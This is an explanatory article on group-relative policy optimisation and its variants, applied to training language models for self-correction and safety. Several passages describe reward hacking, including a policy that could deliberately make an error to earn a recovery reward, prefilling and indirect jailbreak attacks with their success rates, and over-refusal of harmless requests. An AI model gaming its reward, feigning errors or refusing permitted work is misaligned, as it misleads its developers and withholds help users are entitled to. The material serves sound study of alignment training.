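# Group-relative policy optimisation with safety and reflection rewards

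## Training a language model on its own answers, and what self-correction means

Group-relative policy optimisation (GRPO) trains a language model by reinforcement learning, that is, by trial and reward. The model writes several answers to one prompt, a program or a second model scores them, and training makes the answers that scored above the group's average more likely and the others less likely. Since 2025 researchers have used GRPO to teach models to correct their own mistaken or unsafe output. They often add a second reward for reflection, a passage in which the model reviews what it has written and may change its approach. The main open question about these methods is whether the second reward leads to any useful correction.

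### From imitation to reward

A language model writes one token, a word or piece of a word, at a time. Given the prompt and the text so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token and draws one. The survey *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes this in the terms of reinforcement learning. The text so far is the state, the next token is the action, and the model is the policy, which turns states into probabilities of actions. Appending a token involves no chance, so all the randomness is in the policy. A rollout is one complete answer, including any reasoning, that the policy produces during training. The reward is a number assigned to the rollout. In most language-model training, it is given only at the end, and every earlier token gets zero reward.

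Models usually go through two other stages first. Pre-training on large bodies of text teaches them to predict the next token. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then teaches them to answer by imitation, which works wherever somebody can supply good examples. Developers collect prompts paired with good answers and adjust the model's parameters to raise the probability of each token in the answer, given the tokens before it. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert (2025) contrasts SFT with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model of people's preferences. SFT trains the model to match a given text token by token, whereas RLHF works on whole responses and also gives negative feedback about responses to avoid.

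### The policy gradient and its baseline

In reinforcement learning nobody hands the model a text to copy. The training program has only the policy's own rollouts and their scores, and the policy gradient turns those scores into changes in the model's parameters:

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)}\Big[\big(R(x,y) - b\big)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\Big]$$

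Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ a rollout, $\theta$ the parameters, $\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ the probability that the policy gives to that rollout, $R$ the reward and $J$ the expected reward that training tries to raise. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction in which to move the parameters to make $y$ more likely. The sign and size of the advantage, $R - b$, which multiplies this term, determine whether training makes $y$ more or less likely and how strongly. The log-probability of a rollout is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, so the same advantage multiplies every token's gradient. Because of this trajectory-level credit, if an answer goes wrong only in its last sentence, training discourages the good sentences before it just as much.

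The baseline $b$ reduces noise. Suppose two answers earn rewards of 10 and 11. With $b = 0$, training pushes the model strongly towards both answers, and only slightly more towards the better one. With only a few samples, noise can easily hide that difference. With $b = 10.5$, the advantages are −0.5 and +0.5, so training pushes the model away from the first answer and towards the second.

Subtracting $b$ from the reward does not change the expected gradient. The probabilities of all possible answers sum to one whatever the parameters are, so the gradient contributions from a constant reward cancel out on average. *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation* (2026) gives the exact condition, which is that $b$, for a given prompt, must be independent of the answer from which it is subtracted.

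*On Reinforcement Learning and Distribution Matching for Fine-Tuning Language Models* (2022) points out that the simplest baseline is the policy's own average reward. This average shifts whenever the policy changes, so training has to keep re-estimating it. One way is to sample several answers to the same prompt and take their mean reward. This breaks the independence condition because the mean includes each answer's own reward, but the effect is small. According to *Baselines and Score Centering in Policy Gradient Estimation*, the result differs from averaging only the other answers by a constant factor of $(G-1)/G$ for $G$ answers, which the learning rate absorbs. GRPO builds on this group mean.

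### PPO and the KL penalty

Proximal policy optimisation (PPO), the method that GRPO modifies, learns its baseline instead. *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (Schulman, Wolski and colleagues, 2017) described it for simulated robots and Atari games, and OpenAI later used it to train language models. A value model, which may be a separate network, predicts the remaining reward from the prompt and the partial answer. The advantage then measures how much better or worse the outcome was than predicted. Since the value model makes a prediction at every token, PPO can in principle credit some parts of an answer more than others. However, the value model also has to be trained. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a survey of RLHF from a statistical perspective that shares its main title with Lambert's book, lists value estimation among the reasons PPO is computationally demanding.

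PPO also limits how far one batch of rollouts can move the policy. Sampling takes a lot of compute, so developers want to take several update steps on the same batch, but Schulman and colleagues found that doing so without a limit often led to "destructively large policy updates". PPO therefore uses the ratio of an action's current probability to its probability when the batch was sampled. Once this ratio has moved in the rewarded direction beyond a set band, such as 0.8 to 1.2, moving it further does not improve the objective. For example, if a token has a positive advantage and an original probability of 0.10, raising its probability to 0.12 improves the objective, but raising it further does not. Changes that make the objective worse still count in full. On seven simulated robot tasks, scored so that a random policy gets 0 and the best result gets 1, PPO with clipping averaged 0.82. The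 same method without clipping averaged −0.39, largely because of a very bad result on one task.

Clipping restrains each batch's update, but many small updates can still add up to a large change, which the KL penalty discourages. The penalty subtracts from the reward a multiple of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the policy and a frozen reference model, typically the model as SFT left it. This divergence measures how differently the two models distribute their probabilities. The penalty matters most when the reward is unreliable, because it lowers the reward for strange, high-scoring answers that the reference model would almost never have written. If the reference model hardly ever stops to review its work, the penalty also counts against a policy that learns to do so. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) notes that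 some recent training runs leave the penalty out.

### Checkable rewards, judged rewards and reward hacking

For a maths problem, a short program can compute the reward by comparing the final number with the answer key. Safety has no answer key, because whether an answer would help somebody do harm depends on what it says in context. Developers therefore use a judge, which is a classifier or language model that scores the rollout. In *REFLECTOR*, a method for training models to reflect on safety, Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2026) combine two judges and give a reward of 1 for a harmless final answer and 0 for a harmful one. They could have used a program to search for a stock refusal such as "Sorry, I can't", but they rejected this rule as brittle. An answer can apologise and then comply, or decline in words that are not on the list.

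Judges also make mistakes. Yang and colleagues list a bias towards long answers, a bias from the order of the answers, and poor reliability on complicated factual matters. A checkable reward is more dependable, but only for what it checks, and a correct number reached through wrong reasoning still earns it.

Either way, the reward stands in for something developers want but cannot measure directly. Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing what the reward was meant to encourage. Yang and colleagues describe a well-known case, a boat-racing video game in which the agent earned reward for collecting items as well as for winning. The agent learned to circle in one small area, collecting the same items repeatedly, and did not complete the race. A reward for reflection is also an extra reward, like the one for items, and Yang and colleagues warn that every such addition gives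 the policy something new to exploit.

### Correcting, confirming and spoiling

*Training Language Models to Self-Correct via Reinforcement Learning* (Kumar, Zhuang et al., 2024) studies self-correction without outside feedback, in which a model revises its own answer without test results, hints from a person or help from a second model. An answer checker supplies the reward during training but is absent afterwards, so the trained model has to judge for itself whether its answer is wrong. The model answers once, is told that there might be an error and that it should correct the error "if any", and answers again.

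One of their examples asks for the remainder when (n+2)(n+4)(n+6) is divided by 7, given that n leaves a remainder of 2. The first attempt correctly reduces the product to 4 × 6 × 8 = 192, but wrongly states that 192 leaves a remainder of 1. In the second attempt, the model replaces the 8 with its remainder, 1, gets 4 × 6 × 1 = 24 and correctly answers 3. A model can also correct itself within a single rollout, by writing a wrong line, reviewing it and continuing from a corrected one.

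Most people use "reflection" to mean that a model repairs a bad answer. A model may also review its answer and confirm it, whether it was right or wrong, or spoil a good answer by changing it into a bad one. Kumar and colleagues rightly count repairs and spoilings separately, because accuracy alone hides both. A model that repairs five answers in a hundred and spoils five others ends with the same accuracy as if it had confirmed every answer. Before training, their model spoiled more than three times as many answers as it repaired.

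All three events have counterparts in safety. A reflection can turn a harmful draft into a refusal, leave a harmless draft unchanged, or lead the model to refuse a harmless request, which is called over-refusal.

### Why a refusal in the opening words is not enough

A model can check its answer to a maths problem after finishing it, but safety adds a reason to correct course partway through. Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, found that safety training had mostly changed how answers begin. They gave 330 harmful instructions to Llama-2-7B-Chat, an open model from Meta, and 96.1% of its answers opened with "I cannot" or "I apologize". They then took the version without safety training, which gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the instructions, and forced its answers to start with "I apologize, but I cannot". The harmful share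 fell to 2.1%, almost as low as the safety-trained model's.

Qi and colleagues exposed the weakness by supplying the opening tokens themselves. On its own, the safety-trained model gave no harmful answers to these instructions. Given the first five tokens of a harmful answer, it went on to produce harmful output in 42.1% of cases, and given forty tokens, in 57.0%. They attribute this to the training material, because people who write SFT examples do not naturally write an answer that starts to help with something harmful and then breaks off. In reinforcement learning, the gap comes from sampling. Once the policy opens nearly all its rollouts on harmful prompts with a refusal, training has little chance to penalise what follows a harmful opening.

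Young (2026) makes a related point mathematically in *Why Is RLHF Alignment Shallow?*, a theoretical preprint. The expected gradient at a given token depends on how much the choice of that token changes the expected harm of the finished answer. If the opening has already determined whether the answer will count as harmful, later tokens get no signal, because a reward that stays the same whatever comes next produces gradient contributions that cancel on average. Subtracting a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged for the same reason. Young concludes that standard training objectives cannot produce deeper safety, however well developers optimise them. This holds only where the opening does determine the outcome. If a policy recovers from a bad start even one time in twenty, training can reinforce the recovery, provided that bad starts appear among the rollouts and the judge rewards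 recovering from them.

Qi and colleagues tried to supply the missing experience by SFT. They built 256 examples, each pairing a harmful instruction with a harmful answer and a refusal. In half of the training draws, up to 100 tokens of the harmful answer came before the refusal. After this training, the forty-token attack's success rate fell from 57.0% to 4.5%. General helpfulness also fell slightly, with the model's win rate against a fixed comparison model dropping from 51.8% to 49.5%. The examples contain no review of what went wrong, so they teach the model to recover from a harmful start without reflecting on it.

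These tests used Llama 2 and Gemma models, which are now old. Newer papers such as *ShallowDefend* (2026) and *From Shallow to Deep* (2026) still treat the weakness as an established property of current models, though both cite Qi and colleagues for that claim.

An attacker does not need to control the opening words of an answer. A jailbreak is a prompt built to get around safety training, and Ma and colleagues concentrate on indirect ones, which hide the harmful request in a puzzle or a task with many steps, so that the model pieces it together as it works. In their measurements, direct attacks produced harmful text at once, while indirect attacks produced it only after about 20 tokens but succeeded much more often. Because the answer can open innocently, a refusal learned for the first few words isn't triggered, and any correction has to come later, in the middle of the answer.

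Reinforcement learning can strengthen such a correction only if the policy already produces it sometimes. Ma and colleagues judge that ordinary pre-trained models do this too rarely for training to get started, so they run SFT on worked examples of reflection before using any reward.

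## How GRPO and its variants turn rewards into advantages

GRPO keeps PPO's clipped update but drops the value model and uses the group's mean reward as the baseline. The method comes from *DeepSeekMath* (2024), in which the Chinese company DeepSeek described a 7-billion-parameter model for mathematics. DeepSeek objected that the value model takes a lot of memory and computation because it is usually about as large as the policy. DeepSeek also considered it hard to train accurately, because it has to predict the outcome at every token even though only the last token carries a reward.

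### One training step

A training step begins with a batch of prompts. For each prompt the policy writes a group of $G$ rollouts, and a checker or judge gives rollout $i$ a reward $R_i$. The training program computes the mean $\mu$ and the standard deviation $\sigma$ of the group's rewards, and from them the advantage of each rollout:

$$A_i = \frac{R_i - \mu}{\sigma}, \qquad \mu = \frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G} R_j, \qquad \sigma = \sqrt{\frac{1}{G}\sum_{j=1}^{G}(R_j-\mu)^2}$$

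Dividing by the standard deviation, which measures how widely a group's rewards spread, puts every group on the same scale. Every token in a rollout receives the same advantage. Training then raises the probability of tokens with positive advantages and lowers the probability of those with negative advantages, subject to PPO's clipping and a penalty for drifting from the reference model.

Papers differ on whether to divide by $G$ or $G-1$ inside the standard deviation's square root. *Dr. MAS* (Feng, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) uses $G$, as above. *GDPO* (Liu, Dong and colleagues, 2026), a variant for several rewards, includes a worked example that is correct only with $G-1$. For groups of eight, using $G-1$ makes every advantage about 6% smaller. The numbers below use $G$.

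### The full objective

In the notation used so far, the token at position $t$ of rollout $i$ contributes

$$\ell_{i,t} = \min\big(\rho_{i,t}A_i,\ \mathrm{clip}(\rho_{i,t},\,1-\varepsilon,\,1+\varepsilon)\,A_i\big)-\beta D_{i,t}$$

with

$$\rho_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}, \qquad D_{i,t} = q_{i,t} - \log q_{i,t} - 1, \qquad q_{i,t} = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}{\pi_\theta(y_{i,t}\mid x, y_{i,<t})}$$

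GRPO averages these contributions over the tokens of each rollout, then over the rollouts of the group, and maximises the expected result:

$$J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[\frac{L_1+\dots+L_G}{G}\right], \qquad L_i = \frac{1}{|y_i|}\sum_{t=1}^{|y_i|}\ell_{i,t}$$

The expectation $\mathbb{E}$ averages over prompts $x$ and the groups of rollouts that the policy samples for them. Rollout $y_i$ has $|y_i|$ tokens, $y_{i,t}$ is the token at position $t$, and $y_{i,<t}$ is the tokens before it. The policy $\pi_{\text{old}}$ generated the rollouts and $\pi_\theta$ is being trained, so $\rho_{i,t}$ is PPO's probability ratio. The minimum and the clip function apply PPO's limit, and $\varepsilon$ sets how far the clipping range extends on either side of 1.

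The last term of $\ell_{i,t}$ is the KL penalty, with weight $\beta$. $D_{i,t}$ estimates the policy's divergence from the reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ at a single token. It is zero when the two models give the token the same probability and positive otherwise. If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.2 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the estimate is 0.19. PPO-based RLHF subtracts the penalty from the reward, but DeepSeek made it a separate term of the objective so that the advantages would depend only on the rewards.

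DeepSeek sampled 64 rollouts for each question, set $\beta$ to 0.04 and made one update per batch. With a single update, $\rho_{i,t}$ equals 1 when the program computes the gradient, so the clipping had no effect in that run. Training on about 144,000 questions raised the model's score from 82.9% to 88.2% on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, and from 46.8% to 51.7% on MATH, a set of competition problems. Its score also rose from 84.6% to 88.8% on CMATH, a Chinese benchmark outside the training data. These figures compare the model with itself before reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether PPO would have done as well.

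More recently, *Is it RL or Data?* (2026) tested whether GRPO improves on simply imitating the model's own correct answers. It compared GRPO with rejection-sampling fine-tuning, in which the model writes several answers and developers use SFT to train it on the correct ones. With the same prompts, GRPO was 8 to 11 percentage points more accurate on the paper's main test set. On a curated set of prompts, for which GRPO sampled more rollouts, it reached 77.8% and led by 10.9 points. The gap was similar where GRPO had no extra rollouts, so extra sampling does not explain it. One obvious difference between the methods is that GRPO also trains the policy to avoid wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards.

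### Eight answers, each right or wrong

Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and $k$ of the $G$ answers are correct. The standard deviation is then $\sqrt{k(G-k)}/G$. Each correct answer gets an advantage of $\sqrt{(G-k)/k}$, and each wrong one gets $-\sqrt{k/(G-k)}$. For a group of eight:

| Correct answers | Mean reward | Standard deviation | Advantage if correct | Advantage if wrong |
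|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | none correct | 0 |
| 1 | 0.125 | 0.33 | +2.65 | −0.38 |
| 2 | 0.25 | 0.43 | +1.73 | −0.58 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.5 | +1 | −1 |
| 7 | 0.875 | 0.33 | +0.38 | −2.65 |
| 8 | 1 | 0 | 0 | none wrong |

If none or all eight of the answers are correct, the formula would divide zero by zero. Implementations therefore add a tiny constant to the denominator, so every advantage is zero.

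In a group of eight answers, a lone success gets seven times the advantage that each success gets when only one answer fails. If the policy recovers from a mistake in one rollout and the other seven fail, training strongly reinforces that rollout. Once the policy succeeds nearly every time, further successes barely change it, and most of the training signal comes from the occasional failure.

The large number on a rare success can mislead, because it belongs to one rollout among eight. Bay and Yearick (2026), in *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, worked out what the whole group contributes when rewards are binary. Leaving clipping and the KL penalty aside, the group's update is

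$$g = \sigma\,(\bar{s}_+ - \bar{s}_-)$$

where $\bar{s}_+$ is the average gradient direction of the correct answers and $\bar{s}_-$ that of the wrong ones. An evenly split group therefore has the largest multiplier, 0.5, and a group with one success has 0.33. If the program only subtracted the mean, the multipliers would be $\sigma^2$, or 0.25 and 0.11. Dividing by the standard deviation thus raises the weight of the lopsided group from 44% to 66% of the even group's weight.

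Bay and Yearick also calculated how often a group contributes nothing because all its answers get the same reward. If the policy solves a prompt with probability $p$, this happens in a group of $G$ answers with probability $p^G + (1-p)^G$. For a prompt it solves one time in twenty, that is 66% of groups of eight. For Big-Math, a collection of 215,608 problems with recorded success rates, the formula gives 44% of groups.

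Larger groups help but take more compute. To get 95% of the update that unlimited samples would give, a prompt with a 50% success rate needs 11 rollouts, and one with a 5% success rate needs 69. These figures come from exact algebra, which Bay and Yearick checked in a simulation where each prompt had a single adjustable parameter, but they did not train a language model. *Bayes-Adaptive MDPs for Rollout Allocation to Enhance GRPO Training* (2026) treats the number of rollouts for each prompt as a separate choice, which developers can combine with changes to the objective.

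Equal-reward groups do the most damage when every response fails, because the policy has yet to learn how to handle those prompts. *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found that, on harmful prompts, half the groups of eight responses were entirely unsafe.

Rewards on a finer scale cause a different problem. If seven answers score 0.90 and one scores 0.91, their advantages are −0.38 and +2.65, the same as if seven had failed and one had succeeded. Salmani-Zarchi, Rahimi and colleagues (2026) call this low-variance amplification in *MDP-GRPO*. They also point out that subtracting the mean discards the absolute level of the rewards, so a group of good answers and a group of bad ones can produce identical advantages. To address this, they mix in a second advantage that compares each reward with a fixed standard. Together with more varied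 sampling and a cap on the advantages, this raised by up to 5% the share of prompts on which a 3-billion-parameter Llama model met every constraint. Low-variance amplification is a risk with judges that give graded scores, because a difference of 0.01 between two scores may be pure noise.

### What the variants change

*What Broke &amp; Why* (2026), a practitioners' book on reinforcement learning for language models, describes every named variant as GRPO with one or two parts swapped. The best-known ones make these changes to the objective:

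| Variant | Part of GRPO | Replacement |
|---|---|---|
| Leave-one-out | Mean of all rewards in the group; division by the standard deviation | Mean of the other rewards; no division |
| Dr. GRPO | Division by the standard deviation and by each answer's length | No standard deviation; one constant length for all answers |
| DAPO | Symmetric clipping; average per answer; every group counts; KL penalty | Wider upper limit; average per token; only groups with unequal rewards; no KL penalty |
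| GSPO | One probability ratio per token | One ratio for the whole answer |

### Leave-one-out baselines and the standard deviation

A leave-one-out baseline compares each answer's reward with the average reward of the others. If one answer in eight succeeds, it gets an advantage of 1, because the other seven average zero, and each failure gets −0.143. Subtracting the mean of all eight would give 0.875 and −0.125 instead. The two sets of advantages differ only by the constant factor $(G-1)/G$ mentioned earlier, here 7/8, so the choice of baseline has little practical importance. In small groups, one unusual reward can shift the mean a long way. *What Broke &amp; Why* lists a variant called MC-GRPO that uses the median for groups of two to four.

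Leave-one-out baselines entered language-model training at about the same time as GRPO. In *Back to Basics*, Ahmadian, Cremer and colleagues (2024) argued that PPO guards against destabilising updates that seldom happen when training starts from a capable model. In their RLHF runs, PPO's clipping took effect less than 5% of the time, and removing it made no meaningful difference. A plain policy gradient with a learned baseline beat PPO by 3.2% to 20.3% in win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge preferred its answers. The leave-one-out version, which treats a whole answer as one action, also outperformed PPO on every dataset and model they tried. They used Llama and Pythia models on dialogue and summarisation, where answers are much shorter than today's reasoning traces, so the finding about clipping may not carry over to reasoning models.

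The main disagreement is over dividing by $\sigma$. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), which introduced Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), says the division creates a difficulty bias by increasing the weight of very easy and very hard questions relative to the others. Without the division, training maximises the average success rate $p$, whereas with it and large groups, training maximises the average of $2\arcsin\sqrt{p}$, which rises most steeply when $p$ is near 0 or 1. Bay and Yearick calculate that on Big-Math, the division raises extreme prompts' share of the total gradient from 13.9% to 24.7%.

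Whether that is a fault depends on what developers want to train. In Bay and Yearick's simulation, GRPO improved performance on the hardest prompts, while the version without the division stalled on them. There is little evidence from language models. Liu and colleagues trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model to call software tools, with one reward for a correct call and another for correct format. Over five runs, GRPO without the division learned correct calls as well as ordinary GRPO but did not reliably learn the format. That result comes from adding two rewards together, which causes its own problems, so it is weak evidence about training with a single reward. Liu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek dropped the division in its V3.2 model. A developer who wants to strengthen a rare behaviour, such as recovery from an error, has some reason to keep the division.

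### Length bias

Dr. GRPO's other change, which has clearer support, removes a length bias. GRPO divides each answer's contribution by its length. If two wrong answers each have an advantage of −1, and one is 100 tokens long and the other 1,000, every token of the short answer gets a weight of −0.01 and every token of the long one gets −0.001. Training therefore discourages each token of the long answer less, and the policy can lower its penalty per token by writing more. For correct answers, the effect reverses and favours short ones. Dr. GRPO instead divides by the same constant for every answer, such as the maximum length allowed. The bias is older than GRPO, and *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* found it in the code of all five open-source PPO implementations it examined, although it is not part of the PPO formula.

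The paper compared the two methods on a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model, trained on MATH questions and tested on five mathematics benchmarks. Under both methods, answers grew longer as the reward rose, but with GRPO they kept growing after the reward had levelled off. Dr. GRPO's wrong answers were substantially shorter than GRPO's, and its accuracy was about the same. Because the experiment removed both divisions at once, it can't show which one caused the extra length, but the arithmetic suggests that the length term is the likely cause.

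DeepSeek trained R1-Zero by reinforcement learning without SFT beforehand. The model's answers grew longer during training, and many observers took this as a sign that self-reflection was emerging, but some of the growth may have come from the length bias. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* also found phrases like "Aha" and "wait" in the base model's output before any reinforcement learning. R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model, but its reflective answers were not necessarily more accurate.

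### DAPO

DAPO, or decoupled clip and dynamic sampling policy optimisation, grew out of a disappointing GRPO run. *DAPO* (2025), by a team from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, tried to match DeepSeek's score of 47 on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition for strong American school students, starting from the open model Qwen2.5-32B. Plain GRPO reached 30. The team then added its changes one by one:

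| Version, each keeping the changes above it | AIME 2024 score |
|---|---|
| Plain GRPO | 30 |
| Leave cut-off answers out of the update | 36 |
| Raise the upper clipping limit | 38 |
| Penalise overlong answers gradually | 41 |
| Average over tokens | 42 |
| Discard equal-reward groups | 50 |

DAPO's first gain came from changing how it treats answers that hit the length limit. The usual practice is to score them as failures, which penalises sound reasoning for being unfinished. DAPO first ignored these answers, then later added a penalty that grows with length, starting at 16,384 tokens and reaching −1 at 20,480.

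DAPO raises the upper clipping limit on the probability ratio from 1.2 to 1.28 to let rare tokens become more likely, and leaves the lower limit at 0.8. With the usual $\varepsilon$ of 0.2, the objective offers no further gain once a token's probability has risen from 0.01 to 0.012 within one batch. A token at 0.9 has no effective limit, since its ceiling would be 1.08. Common tokens therefore become more likely easily while rare ones stay rare, and in DAPO's early runs the responses within some groups became almost identical. The higher limit should help a policy that seldom reviews its work, because the tokens that begin a review start out with low probabilities.

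Another way to address length bias is to average over all the tokens in a group, as DAPO does. If a group contains one answer of 100 tokens and one of 900, GRPO gives each answer half the weight. DAPO gives each token a thousandth of the weight, so the longer answer gets 90%. The penalty for long, repetitive answers is then no longer diluted. *UNIPO* (2026), an interactive tool for comparing these algorithms, notes that this change introduces a bias between groups. Because DAPO divides by the group's total length, a token counts for less when the answers in its group are long. Dr. GRPO avoids this by dividing by a constant.

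Discarding groups in which every answer earned the same reward added the most, eight points. Those groups have zero advantages, so dropping them loses no information about the reward. The benefit comes from replacing them, because the program keeps sampling prompts until the batch is full of groups with both right and wrong answers. As the policy improves, more groups are entirely correct, so without replacement the useful part of each batch would shrink. The extra sampling uses more compute, but training reached the same score sooner with it than without. Prompts on which the policy always fails still contribute nothing, because the program discards them too.

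The scores average 32 attempts at each problem, which reduces noise, but AIME 2024 has only 30 problems. One problem is therefore worth 3.3 points, and several of the gains from individual changes are smaller than that. Adding the changes in a different order could also have altered how much each one appeared to contribute. The total gain of 20 points is better evidence than the gain in any single row.

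DAPO also drops the KL penalty, on the grounds that a model learning long reasoning has to move far from where it started. *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* gives the further reason that answer-checking programs, unlike learned reward models, stay accurate on unfamiliar text. This second reason does not apply to safety training, where the reward comes from a judge that may score unfamiliar text wrongly.

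### GSPO

Group sequence policy optimisation (GSPO) changes the probability ratio. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Group Sequence Policy Optimization*, developed it at Alibaba after GRPO runs on large models had collapsed, often beyond repair. They blame GRPO's ratio for each token. Such ratios can correct for the difference between the old and the new policy when one averages over many samples, but GRPO has a single sampled token at each position. The ratio then adds noise, which builds up over a long answer. GSPO uses one ratio for the whole answer:

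$$s_i = \left(\frac{\pi_\theta(y_i\mid x)}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_i\mid x)}\right)^{1/|y_i|}$$

GSPO's ratio for an answer is the geometric mean of its token ratios, and it varies much less than they do. Suppose an answer of 1,000 tokens has a positive advantage, and one token has doubled in probability while the rest have not changed. GRPO would clip only that token. In GSPO the ratio for the answer is 1.0007, which is above the upper limit of 1.0004 that Zheng and colleagues set, so GSPO leaves the whole answer out of the update.

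The GSPO experiments used Qwen3-30B-A3B, a mixture-of-experts model, which sends each token through only a few of its many subnetworks. After one update, about 10% of the subnetworks that handled a given answer had changed, which made the token ratios fluctuate. GRPO needed a workaround that replayed the old choice of subnetworks. GSPO trained stably without it and scored higher than GRPO for the same compute on AIME 2024 and two programming benchmarks, although it clipped about a hundred times as many tokens.

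The explanation for GSPO's result is less certain than the result itself. *Group-Relative REINFORCE Is Secretly an Off-Policy Algorithm* (2025) trained the same model with GSPO's clipping, once with the ratio as a weight on the gradient and once without, and the learning curves mostly overlapped. That preliminary experiment suggests that the result comes from clipping whole answers, and that Zheng and colleagues' argument about weights may not explain it.

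By 2026 other researchers were using DAPO and GSPO as starting points. *On the Direction of RLVR Updates for LLM Reasoning* (2026) takes DAPO as its main baseline, and *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) builds on its sampling rule. *ACLArena* (2026) trains all its agents with GSPO because token ratios become unstable over long tasks. Adoption is weaker evidence than a controlled test, and few studies seem to compare all these variants on the same language model with equal compute. The changes with the strongest support are replacing equal-reward groups and correcting the length bias, because the faults they address follow directly from GRPO's formula.

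### An answer that errs and then recovers

Like GRPO, these variants all give every token in an answer the same advantage. In Kumar and colleagues' remainder problem, the model made a false statement about 192 in its first attempt and found the correct answer in its second. Suppose a policy makes both attempts in one rollout, and four of the eight rollouts in its group succeed, including this one. The rollout gets a reward of 1 and an advantage of +1. Training then reinforces the false statement with the same weight as the review that caught it.

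The other rollouts usually offset some of this. If four of the eight make the false statement, only one of those recovers, and the other four make no mistake, then five answers are correct. Each success gets +0.77 and each failure −1.29. The false statement receives +0.77 once and −1.29 three times, so training discourages it on balance. The correction appears only in a successful rollout, so training encourages it. With enough samples, trajectory-level credit can distinguish the error from the correction, because answers containing the error fail more often than answers without it.

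The separation can fail in small groups. If the rollout that errs and recovers is the only success, and the other seven failed through different mistakes, the false statement gets an advantage of +2.65 and no other rollout offsets it. If the policy always recovers, all eight answers are correct, every advantage is zero, and training no longer discourages the error. With an extra reward for recovery, the policy could even score higher by deliberately making an error first.

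Scoring the steps separately helps only partly. *DeepSeekMath* tried this too, with a reward model that scored each step of a solution. *DeepSeekMath* normalised these scores across the group and set each token's advantage to the sum of the normalised scores for its own step and all later ones. If the normalised scores are −1 for an error, +1 for the correction and +1 for the final answer, the error's tokens get an advantage of +1 and the correction's get +2. Training still reinforces the error, though less than the correction, because the error's advantage includes the scores of the good steps that followed.

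GSPO has been criticised on the same point. *Orchestrating Tokens and Sequences* (2026) argues that using a single ratio for the whole answer obscures the credit due to individual tokens, and *HISPO* (2026) argues that it ignores the boundaries between segments of reasoning. But GRPO's token ratios measure only how far each token's probability has moved since sampling, not which tokens helped. Zheng and colleagues offer a version of GSPO that allows a different advantage for each token, but developers still need a way to score the parts of an answer.

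Systems of cooperating models face the problem on a larger scale, since one final reward covers every model's contributions. Feng and colleagues found that sharing a mean and standard deviation across models made training unstable when the models had different roles. They instead computed both separately for each model, over the steps in which it was active. Compared with plain GRPO, average accuracy rose by 5.6 points on mathematics and 15.2 on search tasks. Each model still received the same final reward for its good and bad steps.

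## What happens when the reward is safety

A refusal is rarely harmful, so if the reward measures only harm, a policy can earn the maximum by refusing every request. Developers therefore also have to penalise over-refusal, which requires a way to tell which prompts are harmless. They must choose what scores the answers and whether it also scores the reasoning.

### Matching refusal phrases

The cheapest scorer is a program that searches for stock refusals. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaAlign*, built a training method around one. Every training prompt carries a label, harmful or harmless. An instruction tells the policy to reason about safety between one pair of tags and then to answer between another, replying "Sorry, I can't comply" if the request is unsafe. The program sets $V_f$ to 1 if the tags are in place and $V_r$ to 1 if it finds a refusal phrase in the answer, and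 otherwise to 0. The safety reward is

$$R_s = \begin{cases} r_f V_f + r_a V_r & \text{for a harmful prompt} \\ r_f V_f - r_a V_r & \text{for a harmless prompt} \end{cases}$$

where $r_f$ and $r_a$ are fixed weights.

Zhang and colleagues call this reward verifiable because a program can compute it without a judge. The program checks that the policy refuses prompts with one label and answers prompts with the other, but it doesn't check whether an answer would help anyone do harm. If the policy answers a harmful prompt with safe advice, such as a crisis line number, it receives no reward beyond the format reward.

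The program searches each answer for twenty phrases, including "I cannot" and "I am not". A cooking answer that contains "I cannot stress enough how hot the oil gets" therefore counts as a refusal and loses $r_a$. The fixed reply in the instruction reduces such errors on harmful prompts, but answers to harmless prompts have no fixed wording.

On harmless prompts, a second reward encourages the policy to answer well. A reward model scores the helpfulness of the eight rollouts, and the program normalises the scores within the group, as GRPO does. Answers above the group's mean receive their normalised score as a bonus, and the rest receive no bonus, so a mediocre answer never scores below a refusal in the same format. The policy updates, however, use PPO with a value model.

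Training took fewer than 200 steps on about 6,000 prompts plus XSTest, a test set of harmless prompts that look dangerous (such as how to "kill" a computer process) and harmful ones for contrast. In a PAIR attack, a second model repeatedly rewrites a harmful prompt to try to make it work. These attacks succeeded 67.7% of the time against a 3-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model before training and 4.6% of the time afterwards. Because XSTest was in the training data, Zhang and colleagues measured over-refusal on another set, CoCoNot, where the share of harmless prompts handled correctly rose from 88.9% to 91.3%. A Llama model of the same size improved similarly on CoCoNot but lost 8.3 points on grade-school maths. For a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model, the CoCoNot figure fell from 96.3% to 93.1%.

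The figures for attacks may be too favourable. The evaluation first applied the program that matches refusal phrases and then a safety classifier, so an answer that apologised and then complied could pass in testing, as it could in training. Zhang and colleagues list the program among their method's limitations.

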